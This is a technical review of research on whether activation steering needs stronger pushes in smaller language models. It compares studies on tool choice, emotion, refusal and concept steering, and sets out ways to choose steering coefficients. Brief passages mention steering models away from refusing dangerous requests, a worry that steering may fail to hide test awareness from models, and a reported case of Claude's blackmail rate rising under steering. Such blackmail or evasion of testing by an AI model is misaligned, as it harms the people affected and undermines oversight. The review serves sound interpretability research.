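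Larger models don't always switch more pairs, though. Qwen 3 1.7B switched 69% of all the 15-tool pairs, more than Gemma 3 4B (56%) or Llama 3.1 8B (60%). Further training matters at least as much as size. In the sweep, the base version of Gemma 3 4B switched 80% of pairs at α = 1.0, then fell to 65% at 3.0, while the instruction-tuned 1B model rose to 100%.

Each coefficient is a fraction of that model's own distance between tools. Wu and colleagues don't report how large that distance is relative to the residual stream. If a small model's tool states lie close together, a coefficient of 1.0 in that model could be a smaller relative amplitude than 0.7 in a large model.

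More concepts can also be steered in the larger models of Pythia, a set of open language models of different sizes. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) counts 5 of 23 concept families as steerable at 160 million parameters and 9 of 23 at 6.9 billion.

### Emotion steering up to 3 billion parameters

Jeong (2026), in *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, compared nine models with 124 million to 3 billion parameters, this time in relative units. The method rescales each emotion vector to length 1, multiplies it by a strength and by the length of the stream, and adds it at every layer. The strength is therefore the relative amplitude η of each addition. Jeong tested strengths of 0.005, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.05.

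Jeong distinguishes a flip point, a "sweet spot" where steering works best, and a collapse point, but gives a number only for the flip point of GPT-2, the smallest model. When Jeong steered an aggressive prompt towards calm, the probability of anger, measured by a separate emotion classifier, fell from 0.945 at a strength of 0.01 to 0.041 at 0.02. Jeong recommends starting at a strength of about 0.005 for all nine models.

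These small additions accumulate because the vector is added at every layer. GPT-2 has 12 layers, so a strength of 0.02 adds up to about 0.24 of the stream's length if we ignore how the layers respond and how the stream grows. In Llama 3.2 3B, which has 28 layers, the same strength adds up to about 0.56. The deeper model therefore gets more than twice the total push at the same strength.

To see how well the text survived, Jeong divided its perplexity at a strength of 0.05 by its perplexity at 0.005:

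| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124M | 1.7 | none |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 12 | 24 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 125 | 44 |

The smallest model degraded far less than the largest. A low perplexity ratio doesn't always mean fluent text, though, since Gemma 3 1B's output had collapsed into repeated words, which are easy to predict. Jeong classes the Gemma 2 base model as coherent, but its perplexity fell even further, to 5.0, so it may have been repeating itself too.

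Jeong concludes that architecture, not scale, explains the difference between these outcomes. But the experiment steers only one model size from each family, so it can't separate the effects of the two. The results are still evidence against a simple rule that the usable range moves up as models get smaller.

Steering changed the activation along the emotion vector by as little as 16 in Llama 3.2 3B and as much as 7,591 in Gemma 3 1B. The change is in raw units and the push grows with the length of the stream, so a model with a long stream will show a large change regardless of how much its text changes. The difference therefore doesn't show that the smaller model is hundreds of times more steerable. Jeong attributes much of the difference to Gemma 3's activations nearly all pointing the same way.

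### Larger models that responded less

In Meta's Llama 2 family the trend ran the other way. Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, built refusal vectors for the 7B, 13B and 70B chat models. They added each vector at every token, one layer at a time, and measured how much it changed the probability of the expected answer in two-option questions about dangerous requests. The effect at the best layer shrank as the models got larger, and they summarise it as

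y = 0.081 + 2.4 · e^(−0.42x)

where y is the peak effect and x is the number of parameters in billions. The formula gives 0.21 for the 7B model, 0.09 for the 13B model and 0.08 for the 70B model. Nearly all of the decline falls between the two smaller models, and a further fivefold increase in size makes almost no difference.

A curve with three adjustable numbers can usually pass through three points of this kind, so a close fit doesn't support an exponential law. The formula also fails just outside the range it was fitted to. For a model with 1 billion parameters, it predicts an effect of 1.66, but a probability can't change by more than 1.

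The push may also have been relatively smaller in the 70B model, because Ali and colleagues rescale each vector to the average length of the activation differences used to compute it, without relating that length to the length of the residual stream. If the largest model refuses more reliably before steering, the same change in its logit margin would also look like a weaker effect. Adding 1 to the margin raises a probability of 50% to 73%, but raises 95% only to 98%. All three models moved more when pushed away from refusal than towards it, which Ali and colleagues attribute to safety training having already used up most of the room for more refusal.

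Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) also report that steering consistently worked better on the smaller of two models. In *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, they steered OLMo-2 7B and 32B towards toxicity, sycophancy, hallucination and answers unfaithful to a given text. They used four ways of making the vector and replies of up to 256 tokens.

These runs added vectors at all layers at once, with the same ten raw coefficients for both models. The 32B model has 64 layers and the 7B model has 32, so the larger model received twice as many additions at each coefficient. Someone choosing between these two models can use the result, but it doesn't show which one needs the stronger push.

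### Small models whose decisions moved more

Lin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents*, had models play games from economics, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma and the ultimatum game, while steering them towards six emotions. They added each vector at every token in the middle third of the layers and used the same range of raw strengths, 0.6 to 1.5, for every model.

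They measured how far the decision moved in either direction, as a fraction of the possible range. A second score counts movement only if it goes the way that studies of people would predict, and subtracts movement the other way. These are averages over games and emotions, without step-by-step reasoning:

| Model | Movement, emotion vectors | Movement, random vectors | Movement in the expected direction, emotion vectors |
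|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.346 | 0.349 | 0.039 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.227 | 0.238 | 0.074 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.373 | 0.369 | 0.039 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.278 | 0.281 | 0.044 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.203 | 0.211 | 0.035 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.167 | 0.171 | 0.037 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.157 | 0.154 | 0.000 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.158 | 0.162 | 0.018 |
| Gemma 3 270M | 0.300 | 0.303 | 0.003 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.199 | 0.203 | 0.003 |
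| Gemma 3 4B | 0.228 | 0.231 | 0.001 |

The decisions of the smallest Llama, Qwen2.5 and Gemma models moved more than those of larger models in the same families, while size made little difference in Qwen3. Random vectors moved the decisions just as far as emotion vectors did, so the first column measures how easily a model's decisions are disturbed, not how easily an experimenter can steer them toward a chosen outcome. The results therefore only appear to contradict the idea that small models need stronger pushes.

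The small models' advantage mostly disappears in the last column. Llama 3.2 3B moved about twice as far in the expected direction as the 1B model, and the three Qwen2.5 models moved about equally far.

The strength of the push also had surprisingly little effect on the amount of movement. In Gemma 3 270M, the movement was 0.304 at strengths of both 0.6 and 1.5. In Llama 3.2 1B, it grew only from 0.337 to 0.378. Most of the movement was already there at the weakest setting, so the experiment can't show how small a push would have been enough.

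### An audit with comparable units

The most careful comparison across sizes is Wu, Zhao and Chen's audit of 17 models from five families, ranging from 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. They steered the models towards 24 concepts, such as Paris, Einstein and freedom. For each concept, they measured how much the vector raised the log-probability of the concept's own words relative to those of a paired concept, such as Tokyo for Paris.

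They began with the usual shortcuts: a raw vector, a fixed coefficient, a fixed layer and the probability of a single target token. On this measure, the effect rose steadily from Qwen3 0.6B to 14B, which could easily have been reported as an ability that emerges with scale. The trend appeared only when all of the shortcuts were used together. With the paired-concept measure, there was no significant trend, even with raw units and a fixed layer.

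Even with the push expressed as a fraction of the stream's length, a fair comparison required finding the best layer and strength for each model. Wu, Zhao and Chen first steered every model two-thirds of the way through the network with η at 1. They then chose each model's layer and strength using some of the concepts and tested those settings on the rest. A concept passes if its vector shifts the model towards that concept's words, the paired concept's vector shifts it the other way, and random vectors do neither.

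| Qwen3 | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts passing, one setting for all | 50% | 88% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Concepts passing, setting chosen for each model | 71% | 100% | 79% | 79% | 75% |
| Average effect, setting chosen for each model | 9.4 | 17.2 | 6.9 | 13.2 | 13.1 |

The first row is weak evidence that steering collapses in larger models. The test used only eight concepts, and the chosen layer was too early for every size, since all five models did best when steered about 80% of the way through their layers.

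With the setting chosen separately, the effect rose by 0.31 for each doubling in model size (95% interval −0.11 to 0.73). The models range from 0.6B to 14B parameters, about four and a half doublings, so the interval is consistent with a total change from −0.5 to 3.3, compared with an average effect of about 12. Larger models could still have a moderate advantage, as Wu, Zhao and Chen point out. The Qwen3 sizes were also trained separately, so any trend could reflect differences in training.

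All five models from 24 to 72 billion parameters also showed significant effects, between 4.5 and 22.9. The researchers searched fewer layers and strengths for the largest models and probably missed some of the best settings, so they make no claim about a trend there. For the same reason, the 70B Llama's lower score (4.5, against 11.0 for the 8B one) may not support Ali and colleagues, though it appears to.

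In the terms that Pinto borrows from pharmacology, the audit measures efficacy, or how well steering can work in each model once someone has found a good strength. Whether smaller models need stronger pushes is a question about potency, which the audit doesn't measure. A small model that needs an η of 2 and a large one that needs 0.5 could end up with the same score.

### Models of the same size

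Differences between model families can outweigh any effect of size. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) steered three instruction-tuned models along eight personality dimensions. Llama 3.1 8B shifted by around 50 points, about half of the scale, on three dimensions, while Qwen3-8B never shifted by more than 25. Gemma 3 4B, which is half their size, fell between them, shifting by more than 38 points on two dimensions and less than 28 on the rest.

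Some of this reflects the models' scores before steering, which were already high, so steering lowered scores more easily than it raised them. Even so, two models with 8 billion parameters differed by a factor of two.

Raw coefficients vary far more. They differed by a factor of more than 20 among the three small models that Fan and colleagues steered with probe vectors, so comparing one small model with one large model in those units could suggest almost any relationship with size.

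### A large model that starts its answer again

Large models can also resist steering by correcting themselves partway through an answer, which a test of a single choice would miss. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked five models to explain everyday and technical subjects while using a sparse-autoencoder feature to steer them towards something unrelated. In one case, they asked Llama 3.3 70B how to calculate a probability and steered it towards body positions. The model wrote about standing, sitting and lying down, broke off with "Wait, I made a mistake!", and then gave a mostly relevant explanation, with a stray reference to Snell's law from optics.

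Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4% of steered answers, and in 3.8% the new attempt was better than the first. For Llama 3.1 8B and three Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, the rate of successful restarts was below 1%. Without steering, there were no restarts in 7,892 trials.

McKenzie and colleagues set the steering strength separately for each feature, so that first attempts scored 30 out of 100 on average. Because this method adjusts the push until the damage is about equal, a weaker push can't explain the larger model's restarts, and the restarts don't show whether that model needed a stronger one.

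Much of the behaviour comes from the model reading its own text. When the researchers gave the unsteered 70B model the opening of a steered, off-topic answer, it restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases and nearly always improved when it did. Under steering, it restarted in 2% to 3% of cases and improved in about half of those. So the added vector makes recovery less likely, and the restarts can be explained without assuming that the model senses the steering.

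The researchers took 447 successful recoveries and scored only the text after the restart, with steering still on. Its relevance averaged 54.5 when it followed the model's own correction, 30.4 when it followed an equally long piece of ordinary on-topic text, and 8.7 with neither. Relevant text in the context accounts for about half of the improvement, and something about the correction accounts for the rest.

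A prompt can make models restart their answers more often. The 70B model restarted in 31.7% of answers when the prompt told it to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself drifting, and 14.8% of all its answers improved. The prompt helped the smaller models less.

The evidence for a size effect is weak, since only one model shows the behaviour at a substantial rate. McKenzie and colleagues say they can't separate the effect of that model's scale from the effects of its architecture and training. They also steered it 41% of the way through the network, earlier than in any of the other models. They count only explicit restarts, so they would miss a small model that drifted back to the subject without one.

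### Will steering stop working on future models?

The forum post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* predicts from these observations that steering may stop working as models improve. Models recover from weak steering and lose their abilities under strong steering, so only strengths in between are useful. If better models recover from stronger pushes but don't tolerate more damage, that range will shrink until no strength works. The author is mainly concerned about one safety application, steering a model so that it doesn't realise it is being tested.

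The post includes a small experiment on Gemma 3. The author asked "What type of bird is a caracara?" (the right answer is a falcon) and steered the models with the difference between "owl" and "hawk". At each strength, the author plotted how often the answer contained "owl" and how much accuracy fell on five short coding problems. The larger models became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer. On two more questions, tried only on the three smallest models, the range of usable strengths also narrowed as size increased.

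In the same model family, Wu and colleagues found that the 1B model needed a larger coefficient than the bigger models. Both results can be right because the tasks differ. Calling a falcon an owl contradicts a fact the model has learned, while choosing a different tool from a list does not. A larger model is probably more confident of the fact, so its logit margin starts further from zero and takes a larger push to reverse. In the comments, the author similarly suspects that larger models recall facts through more layers and with more redundancy. If so, the experiment is better evidence about overwriting knowledge than about steering in general.

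Other commenters pointed out that the test used the simplest kind of vector. One, who had developed a method that steers through the model's weights, reported no clear limit on Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 12 billion parameters. The author agreed that better methods might keep working, but said safety would then depend on finding a new method each time models improve. That worry is reasonable even if the trend in the experiment isn't real.

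The forecast also has to be consistent with successful steering in much larger models. The audit found significant effects in models with 70 and 72 billion parameters. Jeong recounts that Anthropic raised its model Claude's rate of blackmail from 22% to 72% by steering towards desperation, and reduced it to zero by steering towards calm. These results show that some behaviours still have a usable range, but not whether that range is narrowing.

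### What the results allow together

Only the tool-calling sweep measures how strong a push it takes to change a model's choice across many model sizes. Two models with about 1 billion parameters or less needed a push that was a larger share of the distance between two tools than models with 4 billion or more did. Above 4 billion, the share needed did not vary consistently with size.

The results that seem to contradict the claim that smaller models need stronger pushes mostly concern different quantities. Ali and colleagues compare effects at a fixed raw push, Lin and colleagues measure disturbance in any direction, and the audit compares each model at its best setting. A small model could need a stronger push to flip than a large one, yet be easier to disturb and reach the same maximum effect.

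None of this shows that small models resist steering in general, or that large ones do. To test either claim, an experimenter would need several sizes of one model family, trained in the same way, and would raise η in small steps on each prompt until the choice flipped and then until the text collapsed. The experimenter would also need to record the unsteered margins, because a model with a larger margin will look more resistant whatever its size.

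## What could make small models harder to steer?

In the tool-calling sweep, Gemma 3 1B and Qwen 3 0.6B needed coefficients a quarter to a third larger than models with at least 4 billion parameters. There are at least seven possible explanations. For most of them, experiments provide evidence that models differ in the proposed way, but not that this difference makes small models harder to steer.

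| Possible reason | What it predicts for a small model | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| It can't do the task | No coefficient works | Tested, and right for the smallest model |
| The concept isn't linearly available | Fewer concepts respond | Partly tested, in one model family |
| The vector is poor | Effects vary, and some go the wrong way | Tested within models; link to size is conjecture |
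| Boundaries between states are blurred | The response is more gradual | Boundaries tested; link to steering is conjecture |
| The units mislead | The difference changes in relative units | Tested for another size trend, not for this one |
| The residual stream is narrow | The text collapses sooner | Conjecture |
| Instruction tuning is weaker | It responds like a base model | Effect of tuning tested; link to size is conjecture |

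### The model can't do the task

Steering from one tool to another only makes sense if the model, without steering, picks a tool that suits the request. If it doesn't, the average states for two tools may reflect only the topics of the example requests, and steering should fail at every coefficient.

Gemma 3 270M fits this description: it stayed at chance throughout the sweep. In a separate test with five tools, Wu and colleagues counted 12 successes in 60 trials at each of the two strengths they tried, which is also what chance would give.

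Competence explains less about the models just above it in size. These models are matched by how many of 15 requests they got right without steering:

| Model | Right tool, unsteered | Pairs switched at α = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B, tuned | 10 of 15 | 45% |
| Gemma 3 4B, base | 10 of 15 | 27% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B, tuned | 13 of 15 | 69% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, tuned | 13 of 15 | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 13 of 15 | 43% |

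The two small tuned models switched far more often than larger base models that were equally good at the task.

Competence could still matter, even if these totals don't show it. The small models did little better on pairs where they got the original request right, but that check covers only the source tool, and the flip point also depends on the target tool. The flip point is A/(A + B), where A is the margin by which the source's state favours the source tool and B is the margin by which the target's average state favours the target tool. If A is 5 and B is 2, the flip comes at 0.71, about where the two small models crossed 50%. If B is negative, a coefficient of 1 isn't enough to flip the choice.

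Gemma 3 1B named the right tool for only 8 of the 15 requests, so weak targets are a plausible explanation. Sorting the pairs by whether the model handles the target tool's own requests correctly would test this.

### The concept isn't linearly available

A model can also contain the information in a form that a single added direction doesn't reach. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* measures this with a quantity called A_lin:

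1. Collect prompts with a one-token answer, such as "Paris is the capital of".
2. Take the residual stream at some layer, skip the remaining layers, and convert it straight into logits with the model's own final normalisation and output weights. Researchers call this shortcut the logit lens.
3. A_lin is the share of prompts for which the right answer gets the highest logit.

A second measure adds a small trained network that can correct the stream before the conversion. If even the network can't recover the answer, then according to the paper the concept isn't there yet and no steering method can work at that layer. Simple steering should work only when A_lin is high. If the network succeeds but A_lin is low, the concept is present, but a difference-of-means vector should fail. On geography questions in Gemma-2-2B, the network reached 100% while A_lin never passed 28%.

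To test this, the paper uses families of prompts with two possible answers, such as Europe or Asia, and five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The rank correlation between a family's highest A_lin and its largest steering effect ranged from 0.86 to 0.91. Part of this correlation comes from families where both numbers are near zero. Among families with an A_lin above 0.1, the correlation was about 0.5 in Pythia 2.8B and Gemma-2-2B, but between 0.84 and 0.93 in the other three.

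The result is harder to interpret because the added vectors differ in length. The experiment adds the raw difference of means, whose length in Gemma-2-2B ranged from 2.4 for natural versus artificial things to 149 for arithmetic. A concept that the model barely distinguishes therefore gets a very small vector, and if steering fails with that vector, it might still work with a larger coefficient.

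The same measurements on five sizes of Pythia give the most direct evidence about scale. The steering effect is the average increase in the target token's probability, in percentage points.

| Pythia | 160M | 410M | 1B | 2.8B | 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the highest A_lin | 0.055 | 0.075 | 0.087 | 0.111 | 0.118 |
| Families with A_lin above 0.1 | 5 of 23 | 6 of 23 | 7 of 23 | 9 of 23 | 9 of 23 |
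| Steering effect | 1.1 | 3.8 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 3.7 |

The paper calls the families in the second row "steerable", but that label depends only on A_lin, not on whether steering worked. Availability rises with model size up to 2.8 billion parameters, then levels off. The steering effect is about 3.4 times larger in the largest model than in the smallest, but it is largest in the second-smallest model. The evidence that size affects steering itself rests on one model with 160 million parameters, where the effect is weak.

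Small models can be steered strongly at layers where the concept is available. In the paper's test on OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, prompts about London were steered towards Paris with a coefficient of 1. At layer 13 of 16, where A_lin was 0.60, the model continued "The capital of England is" with "Paris". Steering at layer 8, where A_lin was zero, had no effect. An experimenter who steers every model at its middle layer could therefore mistake a badly chosen layer for resistance to steering.

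Linear availability is a plausible reason why fewer concepts respond to steering in very small models. There is less evidence that it explains how large a dose is needed, because the Pythia experiment measures effects at a fixed dose and doesn't test for the flip point.

### The vector is a poor one

A difference-of-means vector is an average over examples, so it is useful only if the examples roughly agree. Braun measured this agreement on 36 two-option datasets with Llama 2 7B Chat. For each pair of contrasting answers, Braun took the difference between their activations and computed its cosine similarity to the steering vector. On datasets where these similarities were high, steering moved the logit margin further and moved fewer prompts in the wrong direction. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, which uses the same datasets and model, reports that the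 share of prompts that moved in the wrong direction ranged from 3% to 50%.

Disagreement among the individual differences also shortens the steering vector, which is their average. If the differences all have length 10 and their average cosine with the steering vector is 0.8, the vector has length 8. If the average cosine is 0.3, it has length 3. The same coefficient then pushes activations less than half as far for the model or concept with the lower cosine. Braun found that the least steerable datasets also had shorter individual differences, even before averaging. Steering at a coefficient of 1 may therefore have had a weak effect on these datasets partly because the push was too small, although a larger coefficient wouldn't help the prompts that move in the wrong direction.

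Too few examples can cause the same problem. On most of Braun's datasets, a vector needed about 150 pairs before its cosine similarity with a 500-pair vector passed 0.95. Wu and colleagues normally use two or three requests per tool. When they used only one on Gemma 3 4B, the number of successful switches ranged from 71 to 117 out of 210, depending on which request they drew. With four, the range was 94 to 111.

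The wording of the examples used to build a vector also affects how well it steers. Building vectors from ambiguous requests such as "Should I bring a jacket to Oslo?" reduced successful switches on Gemma 3 4B from 28 to 12 out of 30. Those vectors still identified the right tool for 26 of 30 requests, so a vector can be useful for recognising a choice even when it is poor at changing it.

This could explain a size effect only if small models produced less consistent activation differences from the same examples. That is possible, but these experiments don't compare sizes. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) compared Llama 2 7B Chat with Qwen 1.5 14B Chat and concluded that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* found that A_lin in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model predicted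 steering effects in Llama 3.1 8B with a rank correlation of 0.85. This suggests that the same concepts tend to be easy to steer in both models, but all of them could still be somewhat harder to steer in the smaller one.

Using the same examples for every model may also make the comparison unfair. Bodin and colleagues selected examples that probably came from the training data of Tülu-3-8B. These gave a better vector than random examples in that model, but a worse one in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Both models have 8 billion parameters, so a set of examples can work better in one model for reasons unrelated to size.

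### The boundaries between states are blurred

Janiak and colleagues found that stable regions have less sharp boundaries in smaller models. At a less sharp boundary, the response rises more gradually, but the midpoint of the rise doesn't necessarily move. The finding therefore doesn't establish that crossing the boundary takes a larger added vector in a smaller model.

The earlier toy calculation, in which each layer replaces a position x with 3x² − 2x³, makes this concrete. Let two layers stand for a blurred boundary and six for a sharp one:

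| Final position needed for a flip | Push needed, blurred | Push needed, sharp |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.53 |

Prompts that strongly favour the original choice flip later in the blurred model, and prompts that already lean towards the target flip earlier. The flip points spread out, but their average stays the same.

This resembles the tool-calling data in one way, since Gemma 3 1B's flip points were more widely spread than Gemma 3 4B's, but it doesn't explain the higher average. A more basic objection is that the sweep very probably steered the last layer, which has no later layers after it to create a boundary. Also, one of the two small models is a Gemma, and Janiak and colleagues didn't see the pattern in that family.

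The cause of the sharper boundaries isn't settled. Depth can't explain the difference between Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2-7B, but width could contribute, since their residual streams have 1,536 and 3,584 dimensions, respectively. Capability may matter too. The contrast between similar and dissimilar pairs of prompts was smaller in larger Qwen2 models, and Janiak and colleagues suggest that more capable models make more precise predictions even for very similar prompts.

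### The units mislead

The tool-calling sweep measures each push relative to the distance between tools in that model, not the length of its residual stream. In the sweep, the large model flips at a coefficient of 0.56 and the small one at 0.72. Suppose the tools are 60 apart in the large model, whose stream has length 500, and 20 apart in the small one, whose stream has length 250. The pushes are then 0.067 and 0.058 of the stream length, so the small model flips at a weaker push relative to its stream.

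These lengths are invented, and the real ones could just as easily widen the gap. Wu and colleagues could find out by recording both lengths for each model. Until someone does, the claim that smaller models need stronger pushes is established only in the units of that experiment.

The choice of units can also make smaller models look easier to steer. Deshpande and colleagues combined success, coherence and diversity into one score, and OLMo-2 7B scored significantly higher than the 32B model in eight of 16 configurations and significantly lower in two. However, they used the same raw coefficients for both models. In the audit by Wu, Zhao and Chen, the apparent advantage for larger models also depended on raw units, among other shortcuts.

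### A narrow stream has less room

The residual stream has 640 numbers per token in Gemma 3 270M and 5,376 in Gemma 3 27B. A vector meant for one feature should disturb other features more in the narrower stream.

A random vector typically overlaps more with any given feature in a narrower model. If the vector has length 1 in d dimensions, the squares of its d entries add up to 1. No entry is larger on average than the others, so each square averages 1/d. Any feature's direction can serve as one of the axes, so the vector's cosine with that feature is typically about 1/√d in size. That is about 0.040 for a width of 640 and 0.014 for a width of 5,376.

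The formula implies an average absolute overlap of about 0.8/√d, or 0.0125 at Llama 3.1 8B's width of 4,096. This closely matches the averages of 0.011 to 0.015 that Wu and colleagues measured between random vectors and the directions that set the tool names' logits.

Training could in principle arrange the features to overlap less than random directions do, but there is a limit. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, use the fact that among ν vectors of length 1 in m dimensions, some pair must overlap by at least

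√((ν − m) / (m(ν − 1)))

If a model stores 50,000 features as directions, the largest overlap (absolute cosine similarity) between any two is at least 0.039 at a width of 640 and 0.013 at a width of 5,376. These minimums are only slightly below the typical overlap between random directions. In one study's toy network, which stores more features than it has dimensions, interference from this overlap makes the prediction error fall in inverse proportion to width. Four families of open language models fit the same pattern. This supports the premise that narrow models are crowded, but the study didn't test steering.

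Crowding should mainly affect the collapse point. A push of length 50 changes the reading of an unrelated feature by about 2.0 in the narrow stream and 0.7 in the wide one. If text collapses when these accidental changes reach the same size in both models, the wide model can take a push 2.9 times as long. The flip point depends on how much of the vector lies along the target's direction. The experimenter chose the vector to align with that direction, so the 1/√d rule for random directions doesn't apply. Accidental overlaps can help or hinder the target on a given prompt, so they would scatter the flip points without raising their average.

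The calculation assumes that both models store equally many features and tolerate equally large disturbances. A wider model may well store more features, in which case accidental changes would be smaller but more numerous. The little evidence on collapse doesn't support the argument either. In Jeong's emotion experiments, text from GPT-2, the smallest model, deteriorated far less than text from Llama 3.2 3B, although Llama received a larger total push. The idea that narrow models have a lower collapse point is still conjecture, and even if true, it would be a poor explanation for a higher flip point.

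### Instruction tuning is weaker

Instruction tuning clearly affects steering. Wu and colleagues ran their 15-tool test at α = 0.7 on tuned and base versions of the same models:

| Model | Pairs switched, tuned | Pairs switched, base |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 7% | 7% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 31% | 7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56% | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60% | 43% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73% | 34% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 78% | 62% |

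Raising the coefficient didn't close the gap between the base and tuned versions of Gemma 3 1B. In the strength sweep, the base version was still at chance at a coefficient of 1.0 and reached only 45% at 3.0, while the tuned version scored 100% from 2.0 upward.

Part of the reason seems to be the vectors' direction. Steering vectors from tuned models aligned 1.5 to 1.9 times more closely with the directions that raise the target name's logit than those from base models. Wu and colleagues then kept only the part of each vector along that direction and rescaled it to the original length. At the last layer, this switched all 30 pairs in the base versions of Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B. Base models can therefore be steered with well-aligned vectors, but their difference-of-means vectors are less well aligned, so this explanation overlaps with the one about poor vectors.

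Alignment alone can't explain these results. In the same test, the unaltered vectors switched 77% of pairs in both the tuned and base versions of Llama, even though the tuned version's vectors were better aligned. In Gemma, they switched 97% of pairs in the tuned version and 50% in the base version. The tuned models also received their usual chat format, while the base models received a plain prompt, and several base models were worse at the task.

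Tuning could explain the size effect only if it did less for small models. It had no measurable effect on the 270M Gemma, but it raised the 1B model's success rate by 25 percentage points and the 27B model's by 16. One measurement suggests that small tuned models respond more weakly. When Wu and colleagues replaced the final state of a weather request with that of a greeting, the top token's logit changed by 1.6 in Gemma 3 270M, 7.4 in the 1B model and 14.2 in the 27B model. Most of these figures come from a single pair of prompts. A weaker response also wouldn't raise the flip point by itself, because halving both A and B leaves A/(A + B) unchanged.

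*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) tracks one model, OLMo-2-7B, through six stages, from early pretraining to the finished instruction-tuned model. For each of ten behaviours, the study adds 49 shifts to the model's internal state and scores the resulting text. The region of shifts that produce the behaviour grew with post-training. Across 18 models, larger regions were associated with stronger behaviour (rank correlation 0.68). A larger region should be easier to hit with a badly aimed vector and harder to overshoot with a long one. The shifts were learned through training, so difference-of-means vectors may behave differently. Mapping a 1-billion-parameter model at the same stages would show whether post-training enlarges its regions less.

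## How can the coefficient be chosen so that behaviour changes and the text stays fluent?

The simplest approach is to try a range of coefficients, discard those that harm the text too much, and keep the one that changes behaviour most. This applies the same coefficient to every prompt and token, although some need a stronger push than others. Several newer methods therefore calculate the push token by token.

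### Choosing one fixed coefficient

1. Choose the vector, the layer and the tokens to steer. The coefficient will be valid only for that combination.
2. Double the coefficient until the output turns into loops or stops answering the prompt. This gives an upper limit.
3. Try evenly spaced coefficients below the limit on a set of development prompts, and record both the success rate and the quality of the text.
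4. Discard every coefficient that breaks a quality budget, such as a maximum rise in perplexity. Set the budget before looking at the results.
5. Of those that remain, take the coefficient with the highest success rate.
6. Freeze it and test it once on new prompts.

Suppose the output starts to loop at a coefficient of 16, and the budget allows perplexity to rise by 10%. These figures are invented:

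| Coefficient | Success rate | Perplexity | Within budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 10.0 | yes |
| 2 | 8% | 10.1 | yes |
| 4 | 30% | 10.4 | yes |
| 6 | 61% | 10.9 | yes |
| 8 | 79% | 12.6 | no |
| 10 | 74% | 19.0 | no |
| 12 | 41% | 45.0 | no |

A coefficient of 8 has the highest success rate but exceeds the perplexity limit, so the procedure selects 6. On new prompts, 6 might give a success rate of 57% and a perplexity of 11.1, slightly over the limit. Results are normally somewhat worse on new prompts, as in Raj's tests, because picking the best of several noisy results favours those that were good partly by chance. Leaving some margin below the limit helps. An experimenter who adjusts the coefficient after the final test needs another set of unseen prompts.

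Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip Per Token*, set their coefficients just below the point where perplexity and repetition rise sharply. They steered two models away from toxicity and towards fear or sadness, using vectors of length 1. The coefficients were 2 to 2.5 for Llama 3.1 8B and 30 to 35 for Gemma-2-2B, so a search range that works for one model can be useless for another.

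### Staying near natural activations

In the invented example, some prompts that succeed at a coefficient of 6 had already succeeded at 4, while other prompts need 8. *In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) adapts the coefficient to each token. The method collects activations from prompts on which the model already shows the target behaviour. During generation, it uses the largest coefficient that keeps the steered activation within the region containing 95% of those activations.

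Closeness here means Mahalanobis distance, which gives a deviation more weight in directions where the examples vary less. Suppose the examples are centred 10 units along the steering direction, with a standard deviation of 2 along it and 1 across it. The steering vector has length 10, and the maximum allowed Mahalanobis distance is 2.

- An activation at 0 along the vector and 0 across can move to 14, so the coefficient is 1.4.
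- An activation at 0 along and 1 across can move to about 13.5, so the coefficient is 1.35.
- An activation at 0 along and 3 across can't reach the region at all. The rule then picks the closest approach, a coefficient of 1.

Vogels and colleagues compared this rule with fixed coefficients of 1 and 1.5 and with MERA, an earlier method that pushes each activation until its projection on the vector reaches a target value. The table shows their results for open-ended text, averaged over six models. A positive success score is the net share of failures that steering corrected, and a negative one is the net share of good answers that it spoiled.

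| Method | Success, all three tasks | Perplexity, all three tasks | Success, refusal task | Perplexity, refusal task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-Distribution Steering | 0.55 | 4.7 | 0.86 | 5.8 |
| Fixed coefficient of 1 | 0.32 | 4.3 | 0.84 | 5.1 |
| Fixed coefficient of 1.5 | 0.27 | 4.6 | 0.66 | 5.9 |
| MERA | 0.18 | 7.7 | −0.22 | 14.5 |

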